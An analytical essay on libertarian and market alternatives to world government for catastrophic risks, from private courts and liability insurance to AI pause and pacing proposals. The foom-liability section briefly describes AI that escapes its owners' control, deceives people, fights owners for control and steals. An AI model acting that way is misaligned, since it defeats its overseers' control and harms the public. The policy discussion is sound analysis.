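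His main example is Anglo-Saxon England, where groups of ten to twelve people, at first relatives and later neighbours, pledged to pay one another's fines. Because a group paid for its members' crimes, it had good reason to watch them and to expel persistent offenders. Expulsion was a severe punishment because nobody away from home would deal with a person no one vouched for. The courts generally couldn't compel anyone to accept a decision, but a murderer who refused to compensate the victim's family risked outlawry and a feud.

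Private law also survives in business. Caplan's student thesis, *The Economics of Non-State Legal Systems* (1993), cites an estimate that businesses take three quarters of their commercial disputes to private arbitrators. The banks that issue Visa cards settle their disputes before Visa's own committee, under its own code and without lawyers. Caplan extends economists' usual argument about exit to courts, arguing that customers can leave a private court that adopts a foolish rule, while everyone has to live with the mistakes of public judges.

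These arrangements work best when the parties have agreed in advance how to settle their disputes. Caplan's lecture notes, *The Economics of Anarchy* (2001), identify disputes between complete strangers and claims against defendants without money as the hard cases. Someone who releases a pathogen will probably be a stranger to nearly all the victims and unable to compensate them.

### How two private enforcers would settle a dispute

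In *The Machinery of Freedom*, the economist David Friedman (1995) works out how competing enforcers might deal with crimes between strangers. He imagines a country with no government, where people buy protection from private agencies. In his example, he comes home to find his television missing. His agency, Tannahelp, checks the camera in his living room and finds a picture of a man named Joe Bock carrying the set out of the door. Tannahelp asks Joe to return it and pay ten dollars for the agency's trouble. Joe denies the theft. When Tannahelp threatens to send employees to take the set by force, Joe replies that his own agency, Dawn Defense, will protect him from them.

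Friedman expects the agencies to avoid a fight because fights are expensive. Both would have to pay their employees more for the danger and raise their prices, and a new competitor would take their customers. So they go to a private arbitrator. If the arbitrator finds Joe innocent, Tannahelp compensates him and Dawn Defense. If the arbitrator finds him guilty, Dawn Defense lets Tannahelp collect the television. Once this system was well established, each pair of agencies would choose a court in advance, and courts would compete partly on the quality of their laws.

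Agencies whose customers wanted different laws would bargain. Suppose one agency's customers would pay $20,000 a year for a court that executes murderers, and another's would pay $40,000 for a court that doesn't. The second agency pays the first $30,000 to accept the court without execution. The second agency raises its fees by $35,000 and the first cuts its fees by $25,000, so each agency gains $5,000. Both groups of customers also gain $5,000, because the opponents of execution have paid $35,000 for something worth $40,000 to them, and the supporters have received $25,000 for giving up something worth $20,000.

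By this reasoning, private law would be very strict about weapons of mass destruction, because nearly everyone would pay to keep other people from having them. Friedman similarly argues that an agency that defended a right to murder would have to fight a hopeless war against all the other agencies.

But agencies bargain in pairs, and a dangerous laboratory threatens everybody. Suppose closing one would cost $1 million and be worth $1 billion to the public. If 10,000 agencies split the public equally as customers, each agency's customers gain only $100,000 from the closure, so no agency will pay for it alone. Friedman sees the same problem in democracy, where voters have little reason to study the candidates.

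### Whether the enforcers would become a state

With only three agencies in the example, each agency's customers would gain about $333 million, and any of the three would be willing to close the laboratory. But Friedman warned that two or three agencies might combine and become a government. He felt safer with 10,000, because the customers of any agency that tried this could hire another to protect them. He guessed that the number would be closer to 10,000 than to three, because he thought even a police force for a million people was far too big to be efficient.

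Tyler Cowen, another George Mason economist, doubted that having many protection agencies would prevent collusion. He made the argument in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) and defended it in his *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*. Cowen argued that customers don't want a protection agency whose decisions other agencies ignore, so agencies, unlike supermarkets, need a network of agreements with their competitors. The network has to punish outlaws, either by force or by refusing to deal with them, and it could punish an agency for charging low prices in the same way. The members could then divide the country into territories and levy taxes. He argued that if agencies can cooperate well enough to suppress outlaws, they can also cooperate well enough to collude.

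Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, replied that the two kinds of cooperation have different incentives. An agency that refuses to deal with outlaws protects itself, because outlaws may kill its employees. An agency that boycotts a cheap competitor gives up profitable business for the good of the industry, so it is always tempted to cheat. Caplan also thought that most crime was local. Twenty firms in Los Angeles would deal often with one another but seldom with firms in Boston, so a national cartel would be hard to maintain. Caplan and Edward Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, developed the argument and supported it with case studies of how networks behaved before and after antitrust law.

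Caplan's distinction is a good answer to Cowen, but it implies that catastrophes would be harder to prevent. Every neighbour has an interest in shunning an agency that shelters a known murderer, but an agency that shuns another for tolerating a slightly risky laboratory on another continent loses business now, while the benefit is spread over the whole world. Caplan expects this kind of boycott to fail. If he is right, competing agencies will probably not form a state, but they will also police remote dangers poorly.

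English history gives Cowen's pessimism some support. In Bell's account, kings entered the legal business by backing weak plaintiffs against strong defendants in return for a surcharge on the fine. Danish invasions had concentrated power in the hands of the country's defenders, and Bell adds in a fuller essay, *Polycentric Law*, that kings built an unusually uniform administration in the territory they won back. Royal courts eventually beat the courts of the Church, the towns and the merchants, because taxes subsidized them and kings had more force. One competitor outgrew the rest, rather than forming a cartel with them as Cowen predicted, but private law still lost its independence.

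Hanson (2000) shared enough of Cowen's worry to propose a compromise in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*. He thought even a small chance of severe collusion would put most people off fully private law, so he suggested that private firms make, judge and enforce the law while a central government defended the country and kept the firms from colluding. He hoped public opinion would limit the government to those two tasks. To break up a cartel of armed enforcers, however, the government would need to be stronger than all of them together.

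### An insurer for every person

Hanson's plan for criminal law leaves the state more to do. Early legal systems mostly let victims sue for money, but this fails if the culprit has none. On the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson explained that states introduced police, prosecutors and prisons to deal with such people. He also complained that police officers protect one another when they break the law. *Who Vouches For You?*, on Overcoming Bias, sets out his alternative, which resembles the Anglo-Saxon groups but uses insurance companies instead of neighbours.

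Everyone would need an insurer, or "voucher", to pay any criminal fines they couldn't pay themselves. The insurer would then punish them as their contract allowed. People could lower their premiums by agreeing to prison or exile if convicted, to curfews or ankle bracelets, or to the insurer reading their email. They could also accept joint punishment with a group of friends. Private bounty hunters would find culprits, prove their guilt in court and collect part of the fine. The state would still define crimes, decide whether accusations were true, and set the fines and bounties.

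Requiring people to carry insurance that pays their fines could help with dangerous technology, because a state can fine people for preparing an attack before anyone dies. Suppose the fine for unlicensed work on a deadly pathogen is $1 billion, and an insurer expects courts to convict one in 100,000 biologists each year. The insurer has to charge every biologist about $10,000 a year to cover the fines. If biologists who let it monitor their DNA orders are a tenth as risky, it can charge them $1,000. A fanatic who doesn't care about fines would still have to find an insurer willing to risk paying them. The result might look a little like Bostrom's Panopticon, although people would choose who watched them and could pay for more privacy.

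One of Hanson's readers pointed out that an insurer loses money when a court convicts its client, so it may prefer to destroy evidence or never collect any. Hanson would make faking evidence a serious crime and charge higher fines to clients with more privacy, but a company that deleted its records every week might neither fake evidence nor give its clients more privacy. The same reader worried that a bounty hunter who caught a rich criminal would take money to keep quiet. That would let one culprit off after an ordinary theft, but millions of people could die if the criminal were preparing a pandemic.

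Another problem is what to do with people whom no company will insure. Hanson would consider subsidies for some poor former convicts and suggests that others might have to work for a time in isolated mining or logging camps. He wants severe punishment for anyone who goes without a voucher, and he raises the possibility of denying them the law's protection. A reader objected that this amounts to enslaving people for failing to pay an insurance premium.

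### Damages for near misses

Hanson applied the same tools to AI in 2023. His Overcoming Bias post *Foom Liability* addresses the fear of "foom", in which one AI system improves itself very fast, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson doubts this is likely, but he wanted a policy that would help a great deal if he was wrong and cost little if he was right. Foom would require many unusual things to go wrong together, so he expects many more near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. If owners have to pay heavily for near misses, they will also take care to avoid the worst case.

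He would make the liability strict, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Courts already treat dynamite and pet tigers this way, because it is hard to judge how much care is enough. The damages would be

D = (M + H) × F^N

where *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed sum above zero and *F* is a multiplier above one. *N* counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

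- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owners

Hanson leaves *M* and *F* open. If *M* is $10 million and an AI system does $2 million of harm, the owner owes:

| Conditions that contributed | Damages if F = 2 | Damages if F = 3 |
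|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12 million | $12 million |
| 2 | $48 million | $108 million |
| 4 | $192 million | $972 million |
| 6 | $768 million | $8.7 billion |
| 8 | $3.1 billion | $78.7 billion |

The fixed sum makes even nearly harmless incidents expensive. If the AI did only $10,000 of damage but six conditions contributed, the owner would still owe about $641 million with *F* at 2. The multiplier gives owners the strongest reason to remove a condition when many others are present. Removing one of eight conditions saves more than $1.5 billion, compared with $12 million for removing the only one.

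Counting the conditions would cause trouble in court, since a finding that an AI's values had changed "greatly" would double or triple the damages. Some of the conditions are also ordinary features of useful products. Companies want AI agents that can do many kinds of work, so with *F* at 2 an everyday accident might cost four times as much even if foom is impossible. This weakens Hanson's claim that the policy would be cheap if the danger turned out to be small.

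In 2024 he added that most of the extra money should go to a much wider group than the victims, because otherwise a person might profit enormously from provoking a small accident. He wrote that victims should get not much more than *D*, but *D* is the whole payment, so he presumably meant *H*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the foom scenario, said he could see the scheme helping if it were enforced worldwide. That is a large condition for a proposal meant to avoid central control. A developer could move to a country without the rule, and governments would then need some way to make that country enforce it. AI licensing and treaties face the same difficulty.

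### Harms too large for anyone to pay

Lawyers call a person or company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay the damages a court would order. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the system kills one million people or ten million.

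Limits on what owners can lose can greatly reduce safety. At $10 million a life, a million deaths is a loss of $10 trillion. Suppose a company worth $50 billion can spend $1 billion a year to cut the annual risk of such a disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The public would gain an average of $50 billion a year. The owners can't lose more than the company's value, so they would gain only 0.5 per cent of $50 billion, or $250 million a year, and won't pay for the precaution.

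Compulsory insurance raises the amount at stake. One response to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, initially interprets his proposal as nearly a total ban on advanced AI, but then supports it as a modest improvement on any likely pause. It recommends that the most ambitious laboratories worldwide carry insurance against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion in damages. In the example, taking the precaution would make a fairly priced $100 billion policy $500 million a year cheaper. The company's total saving would be $750 million, which is still too little. The insurer would also know that it would never have to pay more than $100 billion, however many people died.

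Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore have courts use punitive damages to charge developers for that risk before such a disaster happens. A LawAI commentary explains that courts would award these damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm, one its developer can afford, in a way that suggests it could easily have been much worse. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) compares this with Hanson's scheme. Hanson counts features of the incident, while Weil would have a court judge how close it came to catastrophe. Weil's approach fits the damages to the danger better, if the court can make that judgment.

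Suppose near misses in the example are twenty times as common as the disaster and each costs the company $10 billion. If the precaution also halves their frequency, from 20 per cent a year to 10, the company saves another $1 billion a year. Its total saving is then $1.75 billion a year, so the precaution is worth buying.

This success depends on having enough near misses. If they are to carry the whole expected cost of the disaster, then

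damages per near miss = cost of the disaster × (chance of disaster ÷ chance of a near miss)

With damages limited to $100 billion, near misses would have to be 100 times as common as a disaster that killed a million people, and 800,000 times as common as one that killed all eight billion. A danger that gives no warning can't be priced this way, because extinction would leave no plaintiff, no court and no company to pay damages.

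The punishment may also encourage concealment, because a company can reduce its bill by making near misses harder to notice, and this may be cheaper than making them rarer. Hanson's charge for negligent monitoring gives an owner a reason to keep watch, but only if somebody else discovers what happened.

None of these schemes does much about governments. A lawsuit won't deter a state that expects to win a nuclear war by striking first, and a state can exempt its own weapons laboratories from insurance requirements. Liability could plausibly make companies more careful, and vouching might help with individuals, but Bostrom's Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful states have strong reasons to attack, needs another remedy.

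### Defences that watch one another

In *Gaming the Future*, Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute propose ways to provide law and security without a world government. Much of the book is about voluntary cooperation. They favor "smart contracts", programs that hold the parties' money and release it when the agreed conditions are met, with arbitrators chosen in advance for disputes that software can't settle. They also want more secure computers. Someone who took over millions of self-driving cars could drive them into crowds, and more secure software would prevent this without surveillance.

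Contracts and secure software don't stop a determined attacker with a pathogen. *Defend Against Physical Threats*, the Foresight Institute's chapter on weapons, describes two traps. "Small kills all" is essentially Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, and "civilization suicide" is Hanson's worry about a world authority able to destroy everyone. The chapter adds that great power attracts people who want to abuse it, and that even honest officials are vulnerable to extortion. Trying to create such an authority could itself start a war, because a nuclear state might attack first if it expected another to take over the world.

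Their alternative is a set of "active shields", networks of sensors and machines that detect an attack and stop it automatically. Encryption would protect the sensors' data. Several independent bodies would run different parts of the system and watch one another as closely as they watched everyone else. If one part turned against the public, the rest would have to gather enough force to defeat it.

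Cowen's objection to private police also applies here. Shields that can work together to stop a rogue member could also work together against the public. If they distrust one another too much to cooperate, they may be too slow to stop a fast attack. The plan is more promising when the members have lasting reasons to distrust one another, as rival states do, than when they are companies that would all profit from a merger.

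The authors acknowledge that their system would need extensive surveillance. Nuclear weapons are relatively easy to monitor because few people have private reasons to handle uranium or set off enormous explosions. Dangerous biology and nanotechnology are harder to monitor because they use small, general-purpose equipment, and telling a weapon from a medicine may require molecular-level inspection. The authors write that people should be "aghast" at this much surveillance and do what they can to fight it, and they offer their design in case it comes anyway. Governments banned biological weapons in the 1972 convention but still have no adequate way to check one another's compliance. To build the shields, governments would have to let their rivals' sensors into every laboratory.

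## Free-market replies to preventive policing, pauses and treaties

Private law and liability do not cover the largest dangers, so opponents of a world authority also need an answer to threats that only governments can handle. The legal scholar Ilya Somin thinks a few large states can deal with them by agreement. He argued this in *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2008) and later expanded the argument in his essay for the Cato Institute.

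Supporters of world government argue that each country will leave the costs of solving a global problem to the others. Somin replies that this is much less likely when there are only a few large parties. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China emit most of the world's greenhouse gases. Each of them knows that a deal would probably collapse if it dropped out, so it can't count on benefiting while the others pay. He cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protected the ozone layer, and the treaties that lowered tariffs as examples of successful agreements.

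In 2008 Somin thought the big emitters had failed to act on climate change because they believed the costs exceeded the benefits. If he was right, a democratic world government would have failed to act too, since China, India and the United States had nearly half the world's people and could have outvoted or blocked those who supported action.

The argument fits climate change better than plagues. If five powers control four fifths of emissions, the remaining fifth does about a fifth of the harm. But one release can kill billions even if those powers supervise four fifths of the laboratories able to make such a deadly pathogen, because it can come from the remaining fifth. The agreement makes a release less likely only if people who want to cause one don't move to a country outside it.

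### Somin on diversity, exit and despotism

Somin lists three dangers of a world government, starting with the most likely and least serious. It would impose one policy on very different peoples, it would leave people nowhere to emigrate to, and it might become a tyranny. His example of the first is the 15 per cent minimum tax on multinational companies proposed by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About 140 governments endorsed the tax, but he expected many never to pass the necessary laws, whereas a world government could impose it on everybody.

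Somin doubts that a federal constitution would leave most decisions to the regions for long, because central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, especially in crises. His worry about diversity has less force against an agency with one narrow task, such as stopping people from making plagues, because almost every culture wants to prevent them. The objection would apply only if the agency grew well beyond its task, and the history of federations suggests that it might.

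Somin supposes that a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, to show how a small risk adds up. He says this gives a 37 per cent chance of dictatorship over a century, but 37 per cent is roughly the chance that democracy survives (0.99^100). The chance of dictatorship is about 63 per cent. A 37 per cent risk over a century would require an annual risk of about 0.46 per cent.

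The mistake understates his case, though the 1 per cent is only an illustration. He thinks the real figure could be higher, because most of the world's people have little experience of stable democracy. He puts the chance that a world government would turn fully totalitarian within a century or two at "far less than 50 percent", which leaves a wide range of possible values. His main point is that advocates of world government who want to guard against unlikely disasters, such as environmental collapse, should take an unlikely tyranny just as seriously.

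### Hanson's answer to Bostrom

Hanson made a similar demand in his 2018 reply to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom had left out most of the drawbacks of stronger governance because people already knew them, and Hanson answered that people already knew many of the advantages too. He argued that if Bostrom searched the distant future for new reasons to want more governance, somebody should search just as hard for new reasons to want less. Hanson had begun this search in two posts that month. He also doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive, and asked for data showing that they were.

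This is a fair criticism of how people might use the paper, though it doesn't refute anything in it. Someone who reads only about disasters that a world authority could prevent will tend to favour such an authority whether or not it would do more good than harm.

Hanson next objects, in his wording of a legal saying, that "bad cases make bad law". Judges who change a rule to deal with one freakish case may make it work badly in all the ordinary ones. For example, Bostrom's paper mentions extreme measures a government might try if it couldn't monitor everybody, including locking up anyone whom some unreliable indicators give more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Close to that threshold, even if the percentages were accurate, police would imprison about 99 harmless people for every dangerous one. Saving a city might justify this in a single emergency, but it would be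 monstrous as a permanent rule for eight billion people. Officials would also still have the prisons, and be used to filling them, long after the emergency ended.

The saying applies equally to Hanson's own scenarios, such as a world government that kills everyone after a change of mood. He accepts that it may be very hard to weigh extreme scenarios that favour more governance against those that favour less. Before he began to worry about competent governments with bad goals, he suggested improving governments' abilities first, so that people could get the benefits with fewer of the drawbacks.

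He adds that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and suggests studying the policy world's response to fears about nanotechnology as an example. If he is right, a world authority designed for extreme scenarios would be taking on a task that governments are especially bad at. But governments that handle extremes badly will also handle a real black ball badly, so his point is also an argument against doing nothing.

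### Tabarrok's case for faster progress

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that political liberty and rapid invention can lower the risk of catastrophe, and that a global surveillance state would probably raise it, even if Bostrom's hypothesis is true. He sets aside the misery of living under constant surveillance and argues only about survival.

Tabarrok starts from Bostrom's own remark that a vulnerability can close again once people develop a defence. He calls such defences "antidotes" and assumes that every black ball has at least one. Cheap vaccines, better masks or genetically improved immune systems could all defeat an engineered plague. Stronger buildings and more dispersed cities would reduce the damage from easily made nuclear bombs. If humanity could survive once it had every possible technology, the only danger is getting them in the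 wrong order.

Tabarrok then argues that drawing several balls at once is safer than drawing them singly. Imagine an urn with two balls, a black one and its antidote. Someone who draws one at a time has a 50 per cent chance of drawing the black ball first. Someone who draws both together is safe. In an urn of *n* balls drawn *k* at a time, the chance that the black ball comes out before its antidote is

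½ × (1 − (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1))

With 100 balls, the chance that the black ball comes out before its antidote is 50 per cent if people draw them singly, 45 per cent if they draw ten at a time and 25 per cent if they draw fifty. Drawing more at once therefore helps only a little until people draw a large part of the urn together. If there are ten black balls and each needs its own antidote, the chance that all ten antidotes arrive in time is about 0.1 per cent with single draws and about 0.2 per cent with ten at a time. Several antidotes for each black ball would help far more. With nine antidotes and single draws, the black ball comes before all of them only one time in ten.

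The speed of progress matters more if a black ball takes time to do its damage. Suppose a new weapon creates a 2 per cent risk of devastation each year until somebody finds a defence. Civilization has a 36 per cent chance of avoiding devastation if the defence takes 50 years to find, and a 60 per cent chance if progress is twice as fast and it takes 25.

One of Tabarrok's readers objected that a defence has to be deployed as well as invented. A weapon may need only one person to use it once, while a vaccine has to reach nearly everyone. Tabarrok replied that the relative cost is what counts. If it costs an attacker $5 to infect each victim, a vaccine at $1 a dose might be good enough. His reply addresses cost but not time, because faster discovery doesn't speed up the building of factories and clinics to match.

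Another difficulty, which Tabarrok's own appendix raises, is that a good record so far is compatible with a terrible future if invention speeds up enough. He estimates that humanity has made between 220 million and a billion inventions. At the upper figure, a 0.007 per cent risk of destroying civilization for every 100,000 inventions would have left about an even chance of surviving this far. He projects that people might make three billion inventions a year by 2200, and at the same risk civilization would have only a 12 per cent chance of surviving that year. He offers the risk as an upper limit, and reaching 2200 safely would lower it.

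### Why he thinks a world state would add danger

The second half of Tabarrok's argument is about the state that is supposed to prevent all this. It has five main premises:

1. To prevent anything, a world authority first has to stay in power. Tabarrok expects at least 15 per cent of the population to resent and resist it. That is also Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization, so killing the dissenters could itself be a catastrophe.
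2. It would block more technology than its task requires. New industries create newly powerful people, as merchants once became a threat to feudal landowners, and rulers would rather not face them. The inventions they blocked would include antidotes.
3. Being able to solve a problem doesn't make a government willing to solve it. Few countries tax carbon nationally, and most subsidize cars and fossil fuels.
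4. Nothing would keep the authority loyal to humanity as a whole. A religious, ethnic or business faction could capture it and let billions die while doing well for itself.
5. The authority would want dangerous technology for its own use. Bostrom imagines it holding nuclear weapons against states that try to break away, and software that watches everybody on Earth.

The third premise is the usual complaint of public choice economists, and it is the best supported. A review for the Independent Institute makes a related point against the politician Andrew Leigh, who looks to governments for protection in his book on existential risk. The review argues that nuclear weapons exist because governments paid for them. But farm subsidies are an imperfect guide to how officials would behave in a plague. Subsidies survive because a few people gain a lot and millions each lose a little, whereas an official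 who ignores a deadly pathogen may die of it. The first premise is much weaker. Tabarrok gives no evidence for the 15 per cent figure, and a reader pointed out that a state with very powerful AI would have no need to execute people who couldn't threaten it.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion depends on how large the danger was to begin with, as it did with Caplan's estimates. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's hypothesis thinks devastation is nearly certain without central control, so an authority that removed half the danger would have to add almost 50 percentage points of risk of its own to increase the total. Tabarrok's antidotes are a reason to think the original danger is much smaller, and therefore to reject the hypothesis. He has argued for a weaker and more interesting conclusion, that the urn may contain black balls and humanity may still do better without a world state.

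Readers also complained that Tabarrok had turned Bostrom's conditional claim into a recommendation, since Bostrom called for surveillance everywhere only if a single malicious act could cause a pandemic that killed billions. Tabarrok admitted that some of his language was sloppy, but answered that Bostrom's section on policy does call for worldwide real-time surveillance as part of any general protection against such inventions. He also disputed even the conditional claim, because a good enough vaccine would make the surveillance unnecessary.

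Bostrom defines a black ball as a technology that destroys civilization by default, so a technology that vaccines would stop isn't one. Tabarrok objected that this makes surveillance necessary by definition, and he has a point. Nobody who makes a new discovery can tell whether it is a black ball or a dangerous technology whose antidote is ten years away.

Tabarrok's practical advice is milder than his thesis. He thinks moderate international policing, like the monitoring that has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, could remove some of the worst dangers. He would generally rather see governments speed up protective inventions than ban harmful ones, because a mistake in doing so does less damage. Bans also tend to restrain the wrong people. For example, a ban on using lasers to enrich uranium more cheaply would stop General Electric but not North Korea.

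### Cowen, Alexander and radical uncertainty

These arguments became more urgent in 2023, when capable chatbots led many people to call for a halt to AI development. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, opposed a halt in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution.

Cowen argues that nobody can predict the long-run effects of a truly new technology. Nobody foresaw that the printing press would help bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, or that it would spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen would choose to have the printing press again without hesitation. He thinks people who reason their way to an AI catastrophe are fooling themselves. In his view, destruction is easier to describe than a world that copes imperfectly, so they grow more pessimistic the longer they talk. He calls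 every particular scenario "distant", including human extinction.

He then argues that no one can choose to stand still. Americans have enjoyed unusual safety and slow technological change, and he expects this to end whether or not they build AI. Halting would expose them to the same upheaval without any benefit. China might also take the lead, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement when countries couldn't even make the United Nations work. He does support research on making AI safe, and has funded some of it. That May, in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he added that the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

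Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine. Suppose astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or merchants, or they might all be dead. Somebody could list a hundred such possibilities, only one of which is that the aliens kill everyone, but that wouldn't make the danger 1 per cent, because the possibilities aren't equally likely.

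Alexander thinks historical averages don't settle the risk from AI either. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared without killing humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But more intelligent human species repeatedly replaced earlier ones, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. The estimate depends on whether AI is grouped with the inventions or with the more intelligent species. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 per cent and wanted Cowen to name a number too.

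Alexander has the stronger argument on probability, because "distant" could mean 10 per cent or one in a million, and those call for completely different policies. But he doesn't address Cowen's other argument. Someone who puts the risk at 33 per cent can still oppose a pause if it would only hand the lead to less careful developers. That argument requires Cowen to make his own forecasts about China, diplomacy and what happens to a country that turns AI down. It isn't clear how he can predict the effects of delaying AI if nobody can predict the effects of AI itself.

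### The 2023 pause

The best-known proposal that spring came from the Future of Life Institute, which asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 27,000 people signed the letter. In May, Hanson debated the proposal with Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype and co-founder of the institute, on a livestream that the libertarian magazine Reason published as *Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson*.

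Hanson opposed the pause because he saw much of the alarm as a general fear of the future. According to Reason's *Is It Time To Hit 'Pause' on Artificial Intelligence Research?*, which announced the debate, he thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. His example is nuclear power, where the public fifty years earlier thought it could picture a nuclear future unusually clearly and "basically voted no".

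In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson had also argued for waiting, because people would know more about the problem later and money spent on it too early couldn't go to anything else. Tallinn had a good reply to this kind of patience in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, where he remarked that the laboratories talked sensibly about the need to coordinate and be careful but never said when. An economist who wants to wait for better information should say what information would end the wait. By 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work of AI research, which made Hanson's case for putting the problem off much weaker than it had been in 2019.

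### Caplan's bet and Thiel's warning

Caplan, who likes to settle arguments with bets, announced on Econlib in January 2017 that he had bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would not wipe out humanity by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid $100 immediately, since Yudkowsky couldn't collect after human extinction. If Caplan wins, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

The bet's terms are weaker evidence of the two men's beliefs than they seem. If Caplan could otherwise have earned 2 per cent a year above inflation, his $100 would have grown to about $129 by 2030, so the bet is a good investment for him if he thinks the chance of doom is below 35 per cent. If Yudkowsky would otherwise have borrowed at 5 per cent above inflation, he would have owed $189, so the bet suits him if he thinks the chance is above about 6 per cent. Two people who both put the chance at 20 per cent could therefore willingly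 take opposite sides.

Caplan clearly thinks the chance is far lower than that, but winning his bet in 2030 wouldn't show that precautions were a waste. A person has a five in six chance of surviving one round of Russian roulette, so surviving doesn't show that playing was safe.

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, expresses Caplan's fear of world government in religious terms. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, he said that people's default answer to every existential risk is one-world governance. He thought that for AI this would mean an authority controlling all the world's computers. He suggested that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon. Caplan had described much the same process in 2008, when he warned that fear of environmental disaster could justify a totalitarian state.

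Douthat replied that an Antichrist of this kind would probably want the surveillance and military technology in which Thiel invests. That is awkward for Thiel personally, but the bigger weakness in his argument is that tyrants can exploit real dangers as easily as imaginary ones. A fear's usefulness to a tyrant is therefore no evidence that the fear is mistaken. History is also less alarming than Thiel suggests, since eighty years of fear of nuclear war have produced treaties and inspectors but no world state.

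### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. The letter asked the government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already compared governments to Treebeard, Tolkien's wise but very slow talking tree. In June he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for compulsory outside testing of the largest models and government power to block unsafe ones, and in September he called for a slowdown.

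David Sacks, the investor who shaped the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, told him to go ahead. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wanted the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and preferred product liability to government approvals. Sacks told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and warned about China (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

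Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out a fuller plan. Frontier laboratories would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside audits and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. Laboratories would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pleaded for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", and Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

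Sacks's challenge to AI companies to slow down alone is partly persuasive, because a company is more credible when it bears the losses from its own precautions. But if five laboratories are equally advanced and one pauses for three months, the other four carry on, and the most dangerous models arrive about as soon as they would have anyway. The companies therefore want a rule that binds all of them, which leads their critics to suspect a cartel.

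### Capture, delay and tyranny

Opponents of all these schemes tend to run three complaints together. Established companies may use the rules to keep out competitors, delay costs lives and wealth, and stronger authorities may end in tyranny. Each complaint suits some proposals much better than others:

| Proposal | Capture by incumbents | Cost of delay | Road to tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide preventive policing | Possible | High if it blocks useful research | Strong objection |
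| Six-month pause of 2023 | Weak objection | Low if it ends on time | Weak unless a world body enforces it |
| Compulsory tests and audits | Strong objection | Low | Weak |
| Government power to block training | Strong objection | Potentially high | Moderate |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Depends on who must wait | Low | Weak |
| Antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown | Strong objection | Depends on its length | Weak |
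| International pacing tools | Possible | Depends on their use | Depends on who enforces the limits |

Regulatory capture is the most natural worry about tests and audits, because they cost a small company about as much as a large one. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1 per cent of revenue from a laboratory with sales of $20 billion, but half from a start-up with sales of $40 million. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes Sacks on a bill that he says Anthropic wrote, which would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but thought it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

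That is plausible, because the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run costs $3.5 million after four years. A threshold set at, say, a tenth of the largest training run so far would rise as the largest runs grow and would spare most start-ups.

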